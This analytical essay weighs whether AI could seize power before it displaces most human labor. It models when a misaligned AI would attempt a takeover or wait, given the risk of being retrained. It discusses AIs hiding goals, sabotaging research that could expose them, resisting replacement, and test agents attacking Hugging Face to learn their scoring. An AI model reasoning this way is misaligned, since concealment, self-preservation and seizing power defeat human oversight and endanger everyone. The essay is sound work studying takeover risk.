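Alexander estimates several gaps that begin when AI can do 90% of knowledge work jobs.

| Time until | 25% chance it is less than | 50% chance it is less than |
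|---|---|---|
| AI actually does half of knowledge work jobs | 3 years | 10 years |
| AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years |
| People could no longer plausibly stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them | 3 years | 10 years |

He concludes that superhuman AI will probably exist before AI of ordinary human ability has finished spreading. That isn't enough to establish the window, though people sometimes treat it as if it were. His estimates for the first and last rows are identical, so they are no reason to think that AI will become unstoppable either before or after it does half of knowledge work. In the scenario he considers most likely, AI has automated more than half of all jobs by the late 2030s, and the point of no return comes around then or in the early 2040s.

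Alexander calls his estimate in the last row "hand-wavey". Economy-wide displacement would take longer than the estimate in his first row because it includes manual work, and this would give a takeover more time to interrupt it.

### Would slow adoption slow a takeover too?

The time in the last row of Alexander's table is no shorter than in the first because he thinks an AI would probably need to be widely used, as well as superhuman, to become unstoppable. An AI that runs no factories, power grids or weapons has fewer ways to affect the physical world.

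Physical equipment is especially slow to spread. In his debate with Cotra, Lee recalls seeing delivery robots from a company called Starship on a university campus and thinking they were about to appear everywhere. The company had grown a great deal six years later, but he cites it as an example of physical technology taking longer than people expect. His median estimate for AI that could do without humans is 50 years, with a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. If AI needed that kind of independence to take over, the gap would delay takeover at least as much as displacement.

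A takeover could depend on a few sectors that adopt AI early. If an army automated its logistics and planning in three years, while shops, schools and care homes took fifteen, AI might for a time do less than a fifth of the country's paid work but control much of its defense. The chance of a takeover therefore depends much less on the average rate of adoption than on how quickly armies, governments and cloud computing companies give AI authority.

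Slow adoption could also help people prepare. Early users would find flaws in AI systems while those systems controlled little, governments would have time to write rules, and AI could help with safety research. The PhD student thought developers could make it harder for AI to escape from a laboratory than to do useful research in it. If so, AI could do a lot of safety work before it was able to take over.

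But defenders are also slow to adopt new technology. A water company that takes ten years to let AI handle its billing is unlikely to install an AI security system in a month. Slow adoption may also leave people with fewer accidents to learn from. Alexander gives a 50% chance that, before the point of no return, a disaster will scare people as much as the September 11 attacks or the early weeks of COVID did. One of his reasons for doubt is that people may be so slow to give AI control of dangerous systems that superintelligence arrives in a laboratory first.

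Extra years help most if AI also improves more slowly, which could happen if developers had to pay for new chips out of revenue.

### Could competition close the gap?

Managers may not be able to take decades to reorganize if their competitors move faster. A new accounting firm could start with AI and hardly any employees, and if it charged half as much, older firms would have to change quickly or close. Workers at the older firms would lose their jobs even if those firms never learned to use AI. Alexander notes that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than personal computer companies' revenue did at the same stage.

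Some customers will resist having AI do the work. In the PYMNTS survey, 23% of small businesses said they had gained customers who specifically wanted a person to do it. That preference may protect therapists and hairdressers for a long time, but it would do little for people who process invoices.

AI could shorten the gap most by managing its own adoption. Across the economy, that would mean redesigning organizations, winning over reluctant managers and dealing with regulators. An AI able to do all this would already have several of the skills needed to seize power, so displacement might not speed up until AI was close to being able to do so.

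## Would an AI that could take over act at once or wait?

An AI could become able to seize power while most people still have jobs, but not use that ability for years while employers kept replacing workers. Whether a takeover interrupts this gradual replacement therefore depends on when, if ever, the AI chooses to act.

### What the AI would have to weigh

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares an AI's best plan for seizing power with its best plan that leaves people in charge. The choice depends on the chance of success and on four attitudes:

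- **Ambition:** how much the AI values the power it would get.
- **Inhibition:** how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, such as lying or killing.
- **Failure aversion:** how much it wants to avoid trying and failing.
- **Satisfaction:** how much it values its best peaceful alternative.

His example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has a 50% chance of getting away with $10 million, but she would have to live abroad under a false name. Whether she tries depends on how much she wants the money in those circumstances, how she feels about stealing, how much she fears prison and how much she likes her job.

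In simplified notation, if *p* is the chance of success and the four attitudes are *A*, *I*, *F* and *S*, an attempt makes sense when

*p*(*A* − *I*) − (1 − *p*)*F* > *S*.

*A* is the value of the takeover actually available. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith points out that someone might like to rule a flourishing kingdom but not one he first had to destroy with nuclear weapons. An AI that needed allies with other goals would also have to share power with them.

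Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI risk skip most of these questions by assuming that takeover would be very easy, with many ways to do it. On that assumption, the AI hardly needs to consider failure, it can pick a route that avoids whatever it dislikes, and even a slight ambition is enough reason to take over. Bostrom imagined an AI that is told to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world to make sure that it has succeeded. Carlsmith finds the example silly but instructive, because it makes sense only if taking over has almost no downside for the AI.

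If AI improves gradually, takeover won't be easy for the first AI with a realistic chance of it. That AI may have only one or two risky routes and good reason to fear failure. So an AI would have the least clear reason to attempt a takeover early, when it would cut the slow path short.

### Which AIs would reason like this?

The framework applies only to an AI that makes plans, acts on them and carries them through. The AI must also consider seizing power when it plans, and care about what happens in the world over a long enough period. An AI that cares only about finishing a coding task in the next ten minutes gains nothing from a takeover that takes a month.

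Carlsmith expects companies to build AIs that meet most of these conditions, because they want AIs that can run a business or design an experiment. He is least sure that the AIs will have long-term goals, since many useful tasks are short. But some, such as managing someone's retirement savings, are long, and training could also produce long-term goals by accident. For example, an AI trained to be harmless might come to care about preventing harm in the distant future.

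Waiting requires more stable goals than acting at once does. GPT-6 Astra had a successor within three months. A model replaced that quickly could hardly count on still being in use a year later, so if it waited, it would have to rely on its successors to share its goals. Even copies of the same model might not cooperate, because each might want power for itself.

An AI could also act without weighing whether to wait. According to METR, the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have done so mainly to learn how their test was scored.

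### A simple model of waiting

Suppose an AI that acts now succeeds with probability *p*₀. Waiting a year raises its chance to *p*₁, but there is a probability *h* that it loses the option during that year, perhaps because its developers retrain it. If a successful takeover is worth 1 to the AI and everything else is worth nothing, waiting is better when

(1 − *h*)*p*₁ > *p*₀.

Let *p*₀ be 0.4 and *p*₁ be 0.6. If *h* is 0.2, waiting gives the AI a 0.48 chance of taking over, so it waits. If *h* is 0.4, waiting gives it only a 0.36 chance, so it acts at once. Acting at once and waiting give it the same chance when *h* is one third.

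A year later, the AI faces the same choice. The next table continues the example for four years. Its last three columns show the AI's overall chance of taking over, after accounting for the risk that it loses the option first.

| When the AI acts | Chance of success if it still has the option | 5% yearly risk of losing it | 20% yearly risk | 40% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 40% | 40% | 40% | **40%** |
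| After 1 year | 60% | 57% | 48% | 36% |
| After 2 years | 80% | 72% | **51%** | 29% |
| After 3 years | 90% | 77.2% | 46% | 19% |
| After 4 years | 95% | **77.4%** | 39% | 12% |

Even at a 5% yearly risk, the AI has little reason to wait beyond the fourth year, because its chance of success can rise by only five more percentage points. If economy-wide labor displacement took 15 years, the AI would act long before the process was complete.

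The result changes if the AI's chance of success rises slowly because companies and armies take time to hand work to machines. Suppose it takes 15 years to go from 40% to 95%, growing by the same proportion each year. The AI would then do best to wait the full 15 years, until displacement was complete, if its yearly risk of losing the ability to take over was below about 5.6%. If the risk was higher, it would do best to act immediately.

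### Reasons for patience

The main reason to wait is that people may hand over much of the power themselves. In a late takeover, AI systems make themselves useful for years, as they do in Christiano's abrupt failure scenario. They may also secretly sabotage research that could expose them. Companies let them run factories, and rival governments build robot armies because they fear one another. By the time the systems act, they already control the weapons and need only stop obeying orders. They may never have to act openly if people don't get in their way.

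Waiting for better robots would also make an AI less dependent on human workers.

A failed attempt can also leave the AI worse off. Suppose that in the model failure is worth −0.5 to the AI, perhaps because it would lead people to destroy every system that shared its goals. With *h* at 0.4, acting now is worth 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1. Waiting is worth 0.6 × (0.6 − 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.24, so an AI that would have acted at once without the penalty for failure now waits.

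### Reasons for haste

An AI may not be able to wait for years. Developers might discover its goals and retrain it, or replace it with a successor that has different goals. A rival AI might also take over first. In Sotala's example of two competing AIs, fear of this could lead each to try to take over before it was ready.

People could also improve their defenses faster than the AI improved. Its chance of success would then fall over time, and in the simple model it could only lose by waiting. Provoking an early attempt would be a terrible risk if the AI had a 40% chance of success, but at 1% it might help the defenders, since a failed attempt would probably alarm people enough to make them act.

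Some of these pressures are strongest in the early years, when companies replace their models often and people can still switch them off. If people came to trust AI and stopped looking for hidden goals, the yearly risk would fall and waiting would become more attractive.

### How much is peace worth to the AI?

In the model so far, an AI gets nothing unless it takes over. But it might achieve much of what it wants peacefully. Let *c* be the value to the AI of lasting peaceful coexistence, where a successful takeover is worth 1 and a failed one 0. The table uses the earlier numbers, with *h* at 0.4, and assumes that an AI can still live in peace after it loses the option to take over.

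| Value of peace (*c*) | Act now | Wait a year, then try | Never try | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0 | Act now |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.20 | Wait |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.50 | Wait |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.70 | Never try |

A moderately good peaceful alternative only delays a takeover attempt. To prevent one, peace must be worth more to the AI than the better chance of taking over that it will have later. If that chance eventually reaches 95%, peace must be worth at least 95% as much to the AI as ruling the world.

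Peace is also worth much less to an AI that expects people to retrain it. If losing the option to take over meant losing everything, waiting a year and then trying would be worth 0.36, regardless of how good peace was. Never trying would be worth 0.6*c*, which is better than acting now only if *c* is above two thirds.

The size of *c* depends on the AI's goals. Suppose an AI could earn a tenth of the world's resources by lawful means. If it wanted as many paperclips as possible, it would value that share only about a tenth as much as having everything. If it had a modest project that needed one large data center, a tenth might be as good as the whole. One commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* expects misaligned AIs to place a value "very close to zero" on the peaceful alternative, because their values would hardly overlap with ours.

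### Barnett's case for trade

Matthew Barnett, who with Ege Erdil made the case for broad automation, thinks people could make peace much more attractive to AIs. In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), he expects some AIs to have their own goals well before any AI can conquer the world. He argues that such AIs will have good reason to hide their goals and try to escape if their owners can shut them down or modify them at any time. He proposes that people consider letting these AIs own property, make contracts and bring legal claims, while keeping some controls on them.

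Barnett illustrates this with an AI of roughly human ability that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. If it steals, people may switch it off, and it will make no more paperclips. If it can earn money and buy paperclips legally, it will probably end up with more of them. Barnett also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that war is so destructive that some deal would usually leave both sides better off, and that rational opponents fight because bargaining fails.

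Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, replied that an AI with property would still look for ways to get more by breaking the law. Suppose it could double its wealth by secretly starting a pandemic, with a 40% chance of getting caught. Even if it lost everything when caught, it would end up with 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times its original wealth on average.

He also thinks bargaining could turn into extortion. AIs might demand money in return for not attacking, then demand more. As people became weaker and had less to offer, the terms would get worse.

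Byrnes also objects that laws work partly because nearly everyone cares about following norms. He doubts laws would be as stable in a population made up almost entirely of sociopaths, where the police and judges would also be looking for chances to cheat. Barnett thinks culture explains more of our good behavior than biology does, and that AIs facing similar problems would adopt similar norms.

Barnett agrees that some AIs might resort to extortion but thinks people would still be better off than if AI had never existed. In the near term, a pandemic would disrupt the economy and provoke a dangerous backlash from the survivors. Later, people would be easier to harm but would also matter less to AIs, much as hunter-gatherers today rarely interfere with anyone's plans. AIs might also protect less capable agents because they expected to become obsolete themselves.

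His near-term argument is more convincing than his other one, because people who pose no threat may still own land and energy that AIs want, and a norm protecting obsolete AIs wouldn't necessarily extend to humans. *AGI & War* points out that war is so wasteful today partly because people produce most of what is valuable, so an invader who kills them destroys much of the wealth he came for. Once machines do the work, this reason for peace largely disappears. Trade could therefore prevent a takeover during the early years of displacement but fail to do so near the end.

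### Could legal rights keep the peace?

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) makes a similar proposal using game theory. Under present law, an AI belongs to the company that made it. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would gladly replace it with one that shares 80%. The AI therefore has reason to resist, which gives people more reason to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein conclude that people and the AI are probably in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace.

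Some invented numbers show how trade could help. Suppose each side gets 3 if both stay peaceful and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side then does better by attacking, whether the other stays peaceful (4 instead of 3) or attacks (1 instead of 0).

Now suppose years of trade add 5 to each side's payoff when both stay peaceful, raising it to 8. Peace is then the best response to peace, but attacking is still the best response to an attack. With these numbers, each side should stay peaceful if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the other will.

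Salib and Goldstein explain why simpler legal changes would probably not be enough:

- **A treaty not to attack** would be unenforceable, because after a successful attack there would be nobody left to sue.
- **Punishments for bad behavior** would deter little if the AI already expected people to shut it down.
- **A right not to be shut down** would be hard to believe, since people might withdraw it as AIs became more capable.

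Ordinary contracts are small enough for courts to enforce. For example, people might offer an AI computing power in return for a cancer treatment. *Beyond Control* adds that fines could deter an AI that owned property, because it would have something to lose.

Salib and Goldstein's proposal is for AIs of moderate power, which they define broadly. People can switch off a weaker AI, while a much stronger one might have nothing to fear from them and no need to trade. Salib and Goldstein expect people to remain useful for longer than many assume. Even an AI that was better at every task might hire people for some of them because its own time was worth more elsewhere. But an AI that gains from hiring people could still gain more by taking their resources.

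Rights could also strengthen an AI that later turned against people, because it could use its money to buy servers and robots and to gain political allies. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that private law rights would not solve every problem, and they also discuss imposing legal duties on AIs.

### Obeying the law and biding its time

For years, a misaligned AI that intended to obey the law could look exactly like one that planned to take over, because both would do good work, earn money and gain influence. Even the lawful AI might leave people with little power. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, Barnett describes "peaceful human disempowerment", in which people lose much of their share of wealth and authority without violence and still live alongside AIs. That would be gradual disempowerment, even though the AIs had goals of their own.

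An AI waiting to seize power would also take part in the slow path, but only until seizing power looked better than waiting. If it waited until robots did nearly all the work, people would first lose their jobs across the economy and then face a sudden takeover.

An AI's reason for behaving well matters more as its chance of a successful takeover grows. When failure is nearly impossible, fear of failure no longer restrains the AI, so it would hold back only if it was satisfied with what it had or strongly disliked what a takeover involved. An AI restrained only by risk might obey the law at a 60% chance of success but attack at 95%, even if its goals stayed the same.

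## If a takeover is possible first, does the slow path still matter?

The slow path would still matter, because an AI that could take over might not do so. A takeover cuts the slow path short only if four things happen:

1. AI becomes able to seize power before economy-wide displacement is complete.
2. The AI with that ability is misaligned.
3. It tries to take over before displacement is complete.
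4. It succeeds.

Arguments about which ability arrives first bear only on the first of these.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose there is an 80% chance that takeover capability comes before displacement is complete. If it does, suppose there is a 30% chance that the capable AI is misaligned, a 50% chance that a misaligned AI tries in time, and a 60% chance that its attempt succeeds. The chance that a takeover interrupts the slow path is then

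0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.072,

or about 7%. The table shows what happens the rest of the time.

| Outcome | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| No AI can take over before displacement is complete | 1 − 0.8 | 20% |
| An AI could take over, but it isn't misaligned | 0.8 × 0.7 | 56% |
| A misaligned AI could take over but doesn't try in time | 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 | 12% |
| A misaligned AI tries and fails | 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 | 4.8% |
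| A misaligned AI tries and succeeds | 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 | 7.2% |

The chance of an interruption would rise from 7.2% to only 9% if we became certain that takeover capability would come first, but to 24% if we became certain that the AI would be misaligned.

The calculation treats the capable AI as a single system, but several might appear if displacement took 15 years. If five AIs each had an independent 30% chance of being misaligned, the chance that at least one was misaligned would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The real figure would be lower because companies train their models in similar ways. An aligned AI that arrived first might also help stop a misaligned one. Still, the longer displacement takes, the more chances there are for a takeover to interrupt it.

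### Which number matters most?

People who disagree about AI risk would change different numbers. The next table shows how much each change matters. The figures are illustrative, not anyone's published estimates.

| View | Numbers changed | Chance that a takeover interrupts the slow path |
|---|---|---|
| Capable AI will almost certainly be misaligned, try and succeed | 90% for each of the three | 58% |
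| Developers will probably solve alignment | 5% chance of misalignment | 1.2% |
| Trade will give AIs good reason to stay peaceful | 10% chance of an attempt in time | 1.4% |
| Defenders will have strong AI of their own | 10% chance of success | 1.2% |

The order matters most to someone who is already confident that the other conditions will be met. Lowering the chance that takeover capability comes first from 80% to 20% would cut the result from 58% to 15% on the view in the top row, but only from 1.2% to 0.3% for someone who expects developers to solve alignment.

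The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger guesses there is perhaps a 20% chance that AIs able to replace humans will scheme, meaning they will hide their goals to gain power. Using his 20% in place of the 30% chance of misalignment gives 4.8%.

In the 56% row of the earlier table, AI could take over but doesn't want to. This row matters most to Kulveit and his co-authors, because they think people could lose power anyway.

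### Who loses power if AI does what it is told?

Roger, Ryan Greenblatt and Tom Davidson doubt that humans as a whole would lose power if each AI did what its users intended. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his rough notes on the paper, Davidson argues that the convincing versions of the slow path either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power.

He accepts that people would stop earning wages, but those who owned companies and land would still receive income and could have AIs invest it. If AIs earned wages, competition might push those wages down to the cost of running an AI, leaving the AIs nothing to save. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people.

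Davidson's best example is the few dozen people who lead the most powerful countries and AI companies. If developers had solved alignment, these leaders could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading, and they would have strong reason to stop before they lost power. At worst, he suggests, they could sit in a bunker while their AIs competed and later take control of what the AIs had gained. He guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

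Roger asks what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that everyone is starving while the country builds gold statues of AI gods. He can imagine companies run entirely by AI, but expects their shareholders to get most of the profit, as they do now.

Greenblatt adds that people at the top wouldn't need to cooperate. Shareholders and board members want to keep their power, so they would reject any arrangement that their AI advisers said would take it away. Keeping everyone else alive would also be cheap. He puts the cost of feeding all humans at about 1% of world output, a share that would shrink as the economy grew.

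None of this is much comfort to people who own little. Even Greenblatt doesn't think his argument should reassure the typical person, because a few people could keep control while everyone else depended on their goodwill. Most people would then experience much of what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

### Whom would the AI obey?

Kulveit replied to Davidson that an AI can do what its developer wants and still contribute to gradual disempowerment. He expects many AIs to serve institutions rather than the people who nominally run them.

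His best example is the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Its predecessors began collecting customs in about the 13th century. Early kings had a lot of influence over what these organizations collected and could spend the money. Today's king has almost no influence over the organization, though it still bears his title. AIs might similarly collect income in people's names while those people have little control over it.

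Kulveit also asks whom a government's AIs would obey. If they obeyed the president personally, the country would become a dictatorship, which citizens and the rest of the state would resist. If they served the state as a whole, officials might end up merely approving decisions made by the AIs.

Davidson asks why those officials wouldn't foresee this and change the AIs' instructions. He also asks why an AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal goals, such as protecting its people.

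The tax example shows that someone can keep a title and lose the power that went with it. But the king's power over taxes passed to other people, the ministers and members of Parliament, so the example is better evidence that power can move between groups of people than that all people can lose it.

### Can people compete without giving up control?

David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors, thinks competition would force people to hand over control. He imagines two rival groups, each made up of people and AIs. Group A tells its AIs to make the group as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Group B asks for the same but insists that its people stay in charge. Whichever group is then more powerful survives. Krueger predicts that A will survive, but that its people will no longer be in power.

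Greenblatt answers that if B's AI is aligned, it can compete just as hard as A's and let people decide later how to use what it gains. B would then have almost a 50% chance of winning.

He also considers what happens if alignment isn't solved when the competition starts. Suppose B's lead over A is equally likely to be anything from three months behind to three months ahead, and B pauses for a month to work on alignment. B now wins only if it began more than a month ahead, which has a probability of 2/6. If the work has a 50% chance of succeeding, B's chance of winning with an aligned AI is

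2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6.

That is a third of B's chance of winning without the delay. But Greenblatt thinks B would make this sacrifice only once, while he takes Krueger to expect that people will keep making sacrifices for control indefinitely.

Over time, a company falls further behind by growing more slowly than its rival than by pausing once. Suppose human oversight makes a company shrink by 1% a week relative to a rival that has none. If the two start at the same size, the overseen company will be 59% as large as its rival after a year and about 0.5% as large after ten years. A company that instead pauses for a month and then grows at the same rate as its rival stays only a month behind.

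Oversight might remain expensive even if AIs were aligned, because people would still need evidence that they were. Krueger expects good evidence to be very costly, so those who release their AI without it will tend to win. Governments could require every company to produce this evidence, but they would also need to reach an agreement with rival governments.

Some people might also give up control willingly. In the discussion of Davidson's notes, one of Kulveit's co-authors describes a bargain in which someone stays rich and powerful for a hundred years and then lets an AI take over. Each person who accepts gains an advantage now, which pressures others to accept too. Davidson doesn't see why someone offered this bargain couldn't instead hand control to an AI that represented their interests.

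### Do the losses feed one another?

The same co-author objects that Davidson considers the economy, culture and the state separately, even though losses in one can cause losses in the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can pay for lobbying and advertising. If they persuade people that handing power to AI is good, voters may let governments and employers hand it over faster.

Davidson asks why the feedback wouldn't work in people's favor, since they now have most of the money and could use it to protect their influence over culture and the state.

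A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose people lose 10 points of influence over the economy, and each loss causes another one half as large elsewhere. The total is 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, which approaches 20 points. If each loss causes another that is 90% as large, the total approaches 100. In general, a first loss of *d* leads to a total of

*d* / (1 − *k*),

where *k* is the size of each loss relative to the one before. If *k* is 1 or more, the losses continue until people have no influence left. Nobody has measured *k*, and examples can only suggest whether it is large or small.

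As an example of a strong effect, Kulveit claims that anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan influence what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than they are. If so, owning most of the money wouldn't protect people from a culture produced mainly by AI. Davidson replies that humans would own the AIs that produced it. But an owner may want only the profit, and another participant in the discussion points out that human-owned companies already compete to produce clickbait.

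Even people with savings would depend more on the state. If thieves take a worker's savings, she can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. People who lived entirely on investments would be in the pensioner's position, relying on the state to enforce their property rights.

### How did kings lose their power?

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and another of Kulveit's co-authors, uses history to argue that owning things may not be enough. In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he said that English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution owned the land and had the political connections, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth from industry. He also asked how kings who had once owned everything and held absolute power became figureheads.

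A commenter on Davidson's notes objects that kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament, James II was deposed after trying to defy it, and French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI. Later British kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully, but they knew what had happened to kings who refused. The commenter thinks the AI equivalent would be violent takeovers in some countries, followed by peaceful surrender in others.

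Ideas also played a part. The best writers were mostly commoners, and many argued for giving power to the people. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire even though he opposed its privileges, because few of its defenders were as witty. AI writers might similarly persuade people to give AI more power.

The commenter doubts that AI would have the same advantage. Even if people who wanted to keep humans in charge paid for only 1% of the AI writers, those writers might be almost as entertaining as the other 99%. Readers could then choose the side they preferred, a choice Louis XVI's court didn't have.

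The history of kings supports Duvenaud's claim that a legal right to power doesn't guarantee control. It is much weaker evidence that rulers lose control without a fight. Duvenaud doesn't claim his argument is decisive. He thinks humans might collect a small share of AI's output forever, but would be very vulnerable.

### Slow dependence, then a seizure

A country could follow the slow path for years and then suffer a sudden takeover, as in the abrupt failure Christiano describes. One of Kulveit's co-authors is interested in gradual disempowerment partly because it may make a takeover more likely, just as races between AI developers do.

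Displacement could also remove a misaligned AI's reason to keep people alive. In the discussion of Davidson's notes, one participant observes that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens, and thinks this is because those governments needed people economically.

In the earlier calculation, there was a 12% chance that a misaligned AI could take over but didn't try before displacement was complete. Suppose two thirds of these AIs try later, when people depend on them completely, and 95% of those attempts succeed. That adds

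0.12 × 2/3 × 0.95 = 0.076,

or 7.6%. In this example, a takeover is slightly more likely to follow the slow path than to interrupt it.

Duvenaud thinks the most likely future is one in which people go some way down the slow path before alignment fails or a much faster takeover happens. He puts the chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of almost everything he values, at 70 to 80%. This figure covers both slow and sudden causes, so we can't use it to estimate how often a sudden takeover would interrupt the slow path.

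A failed takeover attempt could also stop the slow path, at least for a while. Governments might respond by switching off similar systems and banning AI from power grids and armies, and employers might have to rehire people. In the calculation, two attempts fail for every three that succeed.

How far a government cut back on AI after a failed takeover attempt would depend on how much of the country's work AI was doing by then. A country in which AI did 10% of the work could probably manage without it. If AI did 60%, and few people still knew how to run the hospitals and railways, the government might have to keep using the same systems under closer supervision. It might even give AI more power by buying new systems to guard against the old ones.

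### Would people revolt first?

People might also fight over AI long before it took most jobs or became able to seize power. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment portray society as too passive because they include feedback that makes people's losses worse but neglect feedback that could limit them, such as strikes, protests and political movements. If such a response reversed half of each change, the earlier sum would become 10 − 5 + 2.5 and so on, or about 6.7 points instead of 20.

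He expects a political split between people whose income depends on AI companies, who would defend the technology, and people who have lost jobs or independence because of it, who would organize against it. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and more recently Hollywood writers went on strike partly to get rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers at risk now are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organize than workers in earlier waves of automation.

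This conflict could start before AI was very capable. A healthy bank can fail if enough customers believe it will fail and withdraw their money. People might similarly act on the belief that superhuman AI was coming, whether or not it was. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which such reactions become strong enough to change how people develop, use or govern AI. Those changes could prevent superhuman AI from arriving.

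Jedlička also expects countries to follow different paths. The European Union's worker protections might soften the shock of job losses, while China's government could control the technology and public discussion of it. One country might restrict AI after a revolt while companies in another kept replacing workers. That would make a single, worldwide slide into disempowerment less likely, though countries that restricted AI would have to compete with those that didn't.

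His historical examples show that people resist new machines, but not that they can stop them, and he concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Duvenaud expects governments to suppress unrest once 30 or 40% of people have no work and plenty of time to protest, because the state couldn't survive tolerating protest on that scale. A revolt would therefore have a better chance while the government still needed people as workers, soldiers and police.

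Jedlička doesn't predict who would win a revolt. A government that crushed one might strengthen the existing order for decades. He also allows that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest broke out, and that an AI might attempt a takeover whatever the public did.

Even a successful revolt could make it more likely that AI became capable of a takeover before it had finished displacing workers. If protesters won a ban on replacing workers but no limits on AI development, displacement might take 25 years instead of 15 while AI kept improving at the same rate. A misaligned AI would then have ten more years to seize power before displacement was complete. A ban on training more capable models would delay takeover capability too.

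## Which measurements and forecasts would show the order?

To tell whether AI is approaching the ability to seize power faster than the ability to do ordinary jobs, researchers would have to measure progress toward both in the same unit. Published measurements mostly use different units, such as task length for software and percentages for office work.

### Hacking and office work on one scale

Time horizon could serve as a common unit. Suppose AI has a one-hour horizon in both hacking and office work, and that the horizon doubles every four months in hacking but every eight months in office work. After two years, the horizon would be 64 hours in hacking and 8 hours in office work.

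The series for hacking and office work have to use the same success rate. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was about four times as long as its 80% horizon. If a researcher measured a 64-hour horizon for hacking at 50% and an 8-hour horizon for office work at 80%, AI's lead in hacking would look eightfold. If the same ratio held for office work, its 50% horizon would be about 32 hours, and the lead would be twofold.

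The tasks should also be equally easy to check. In a 2026 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt predicted that by the end of the year AI would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on fairly difficult software tasks that are easy to check. On METR's tasks, the best models' horizon is about a week. If a computer scores the hacking tasks but a manager has to judge the office tasks, comparing the two would partly measure how easy each is to check.

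Even a fair comparison wouldn't show which comes first, because displacing labor and seizing power may require very different horizons. Suppose AI can do most office jobs once its office-work horizon reaches 40 hours, but can't seize power until its hacking horizon reaches 2,000 hours, about a working year. At the rates above, it would reach the office threshold after 43 months and the hacking threshold after 44. If a 500-hour hacking horizon were enough, it would reach that threshold after 36 months, seven months before it could do most office jobs.

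Nobody knows where such thresholds are, even for programming. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, says it is unclear what time horizon would let AI replace software engineers, or whether any finite horizon would. Kokotajlo, who leads the group, had required an 80% time horizon of three years. He cut this to one year because one new model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone moves the forecast date about six months earlier.

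### Counting the work AI does alone

Another possible unit is the share of work that AI does without human help. Suppose an AI laboratory and an insurance company each pick 100 tasks at random from last year's work and give them to the best available AI every six months. If the AI finishes 70 of the laboratory's tasks and 20 of the insurer's, it is further along in research than in insurance. This comparison doesn't require timing humans. Fixing the tasks in advance would also avoid a problem OpenAI reported, that staff may change what they hand over as models improve. But the 30 laboratory tasks that the AI can't do might be the most important ones.

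Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who assume advanced AI is far off should reconsider if AI completes software projects of several weeks by itself or substantially automates more than half of AI research. Either event would be a reason to expect sooner both AI that can displace human labor across the economy and AI that can suddenly seize power. But it would be little evidence of which comes first unless someone measured AI on ordinary work in the same way.

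AI companies more often report how much faster their staff work with AI. Epoch AI looked for this speedup in the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. It had AI models estimate how long each change by 41 core contributors would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimated time exceeded 24 hours on 8% of the days when someone contributed, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or worked differently.

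The AI Futures Project uses the speedup to predict when AI will reach Automated Coder, the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group extrapolates the gain, which is the speedup minus 1, because a speedup of 1 means AI provides no help. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI made engineers twice as fast, that the gain doubled every five months, and that Automated Coder required a speedup of 20. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

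One commenter on the AI Futures Project post objected that people could become far more productive while AI remained unable to do anything without them. Another thought that AI would move continuously from helping engineers to replacing them, so the speedup was still a reasonable guide. That may be true of programming, which companies already hand over to AI in larger and larger pieces. It is less likely in a job with one task that is hard to automate. Staff at an insurance office, for example, could become ten times as productive and still have to visit every damaged property.

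### A table of indicators

In the table, "takeover" means that a rise makes it more likely that AI becomes able to seize power before economy-wide displacement is complete. "Displacement" means that a rise makes the opposite order more likely.

| Indicator | What it measures | A rise favors | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between internal and public models | How far a developer's best AI is ahead of what employers can buy | Takeover | The developer may be using the delay to make the model safer |
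| Share of computing power spent on AI research | How much goes to experiments and training instead of customers | Takeover | Total computing power may grow so fast that customers get more anyway |
| Share of AI research done without human help | How close AI is to improving itself | Takeover | Staff may hand over only the tasks that suit AI |
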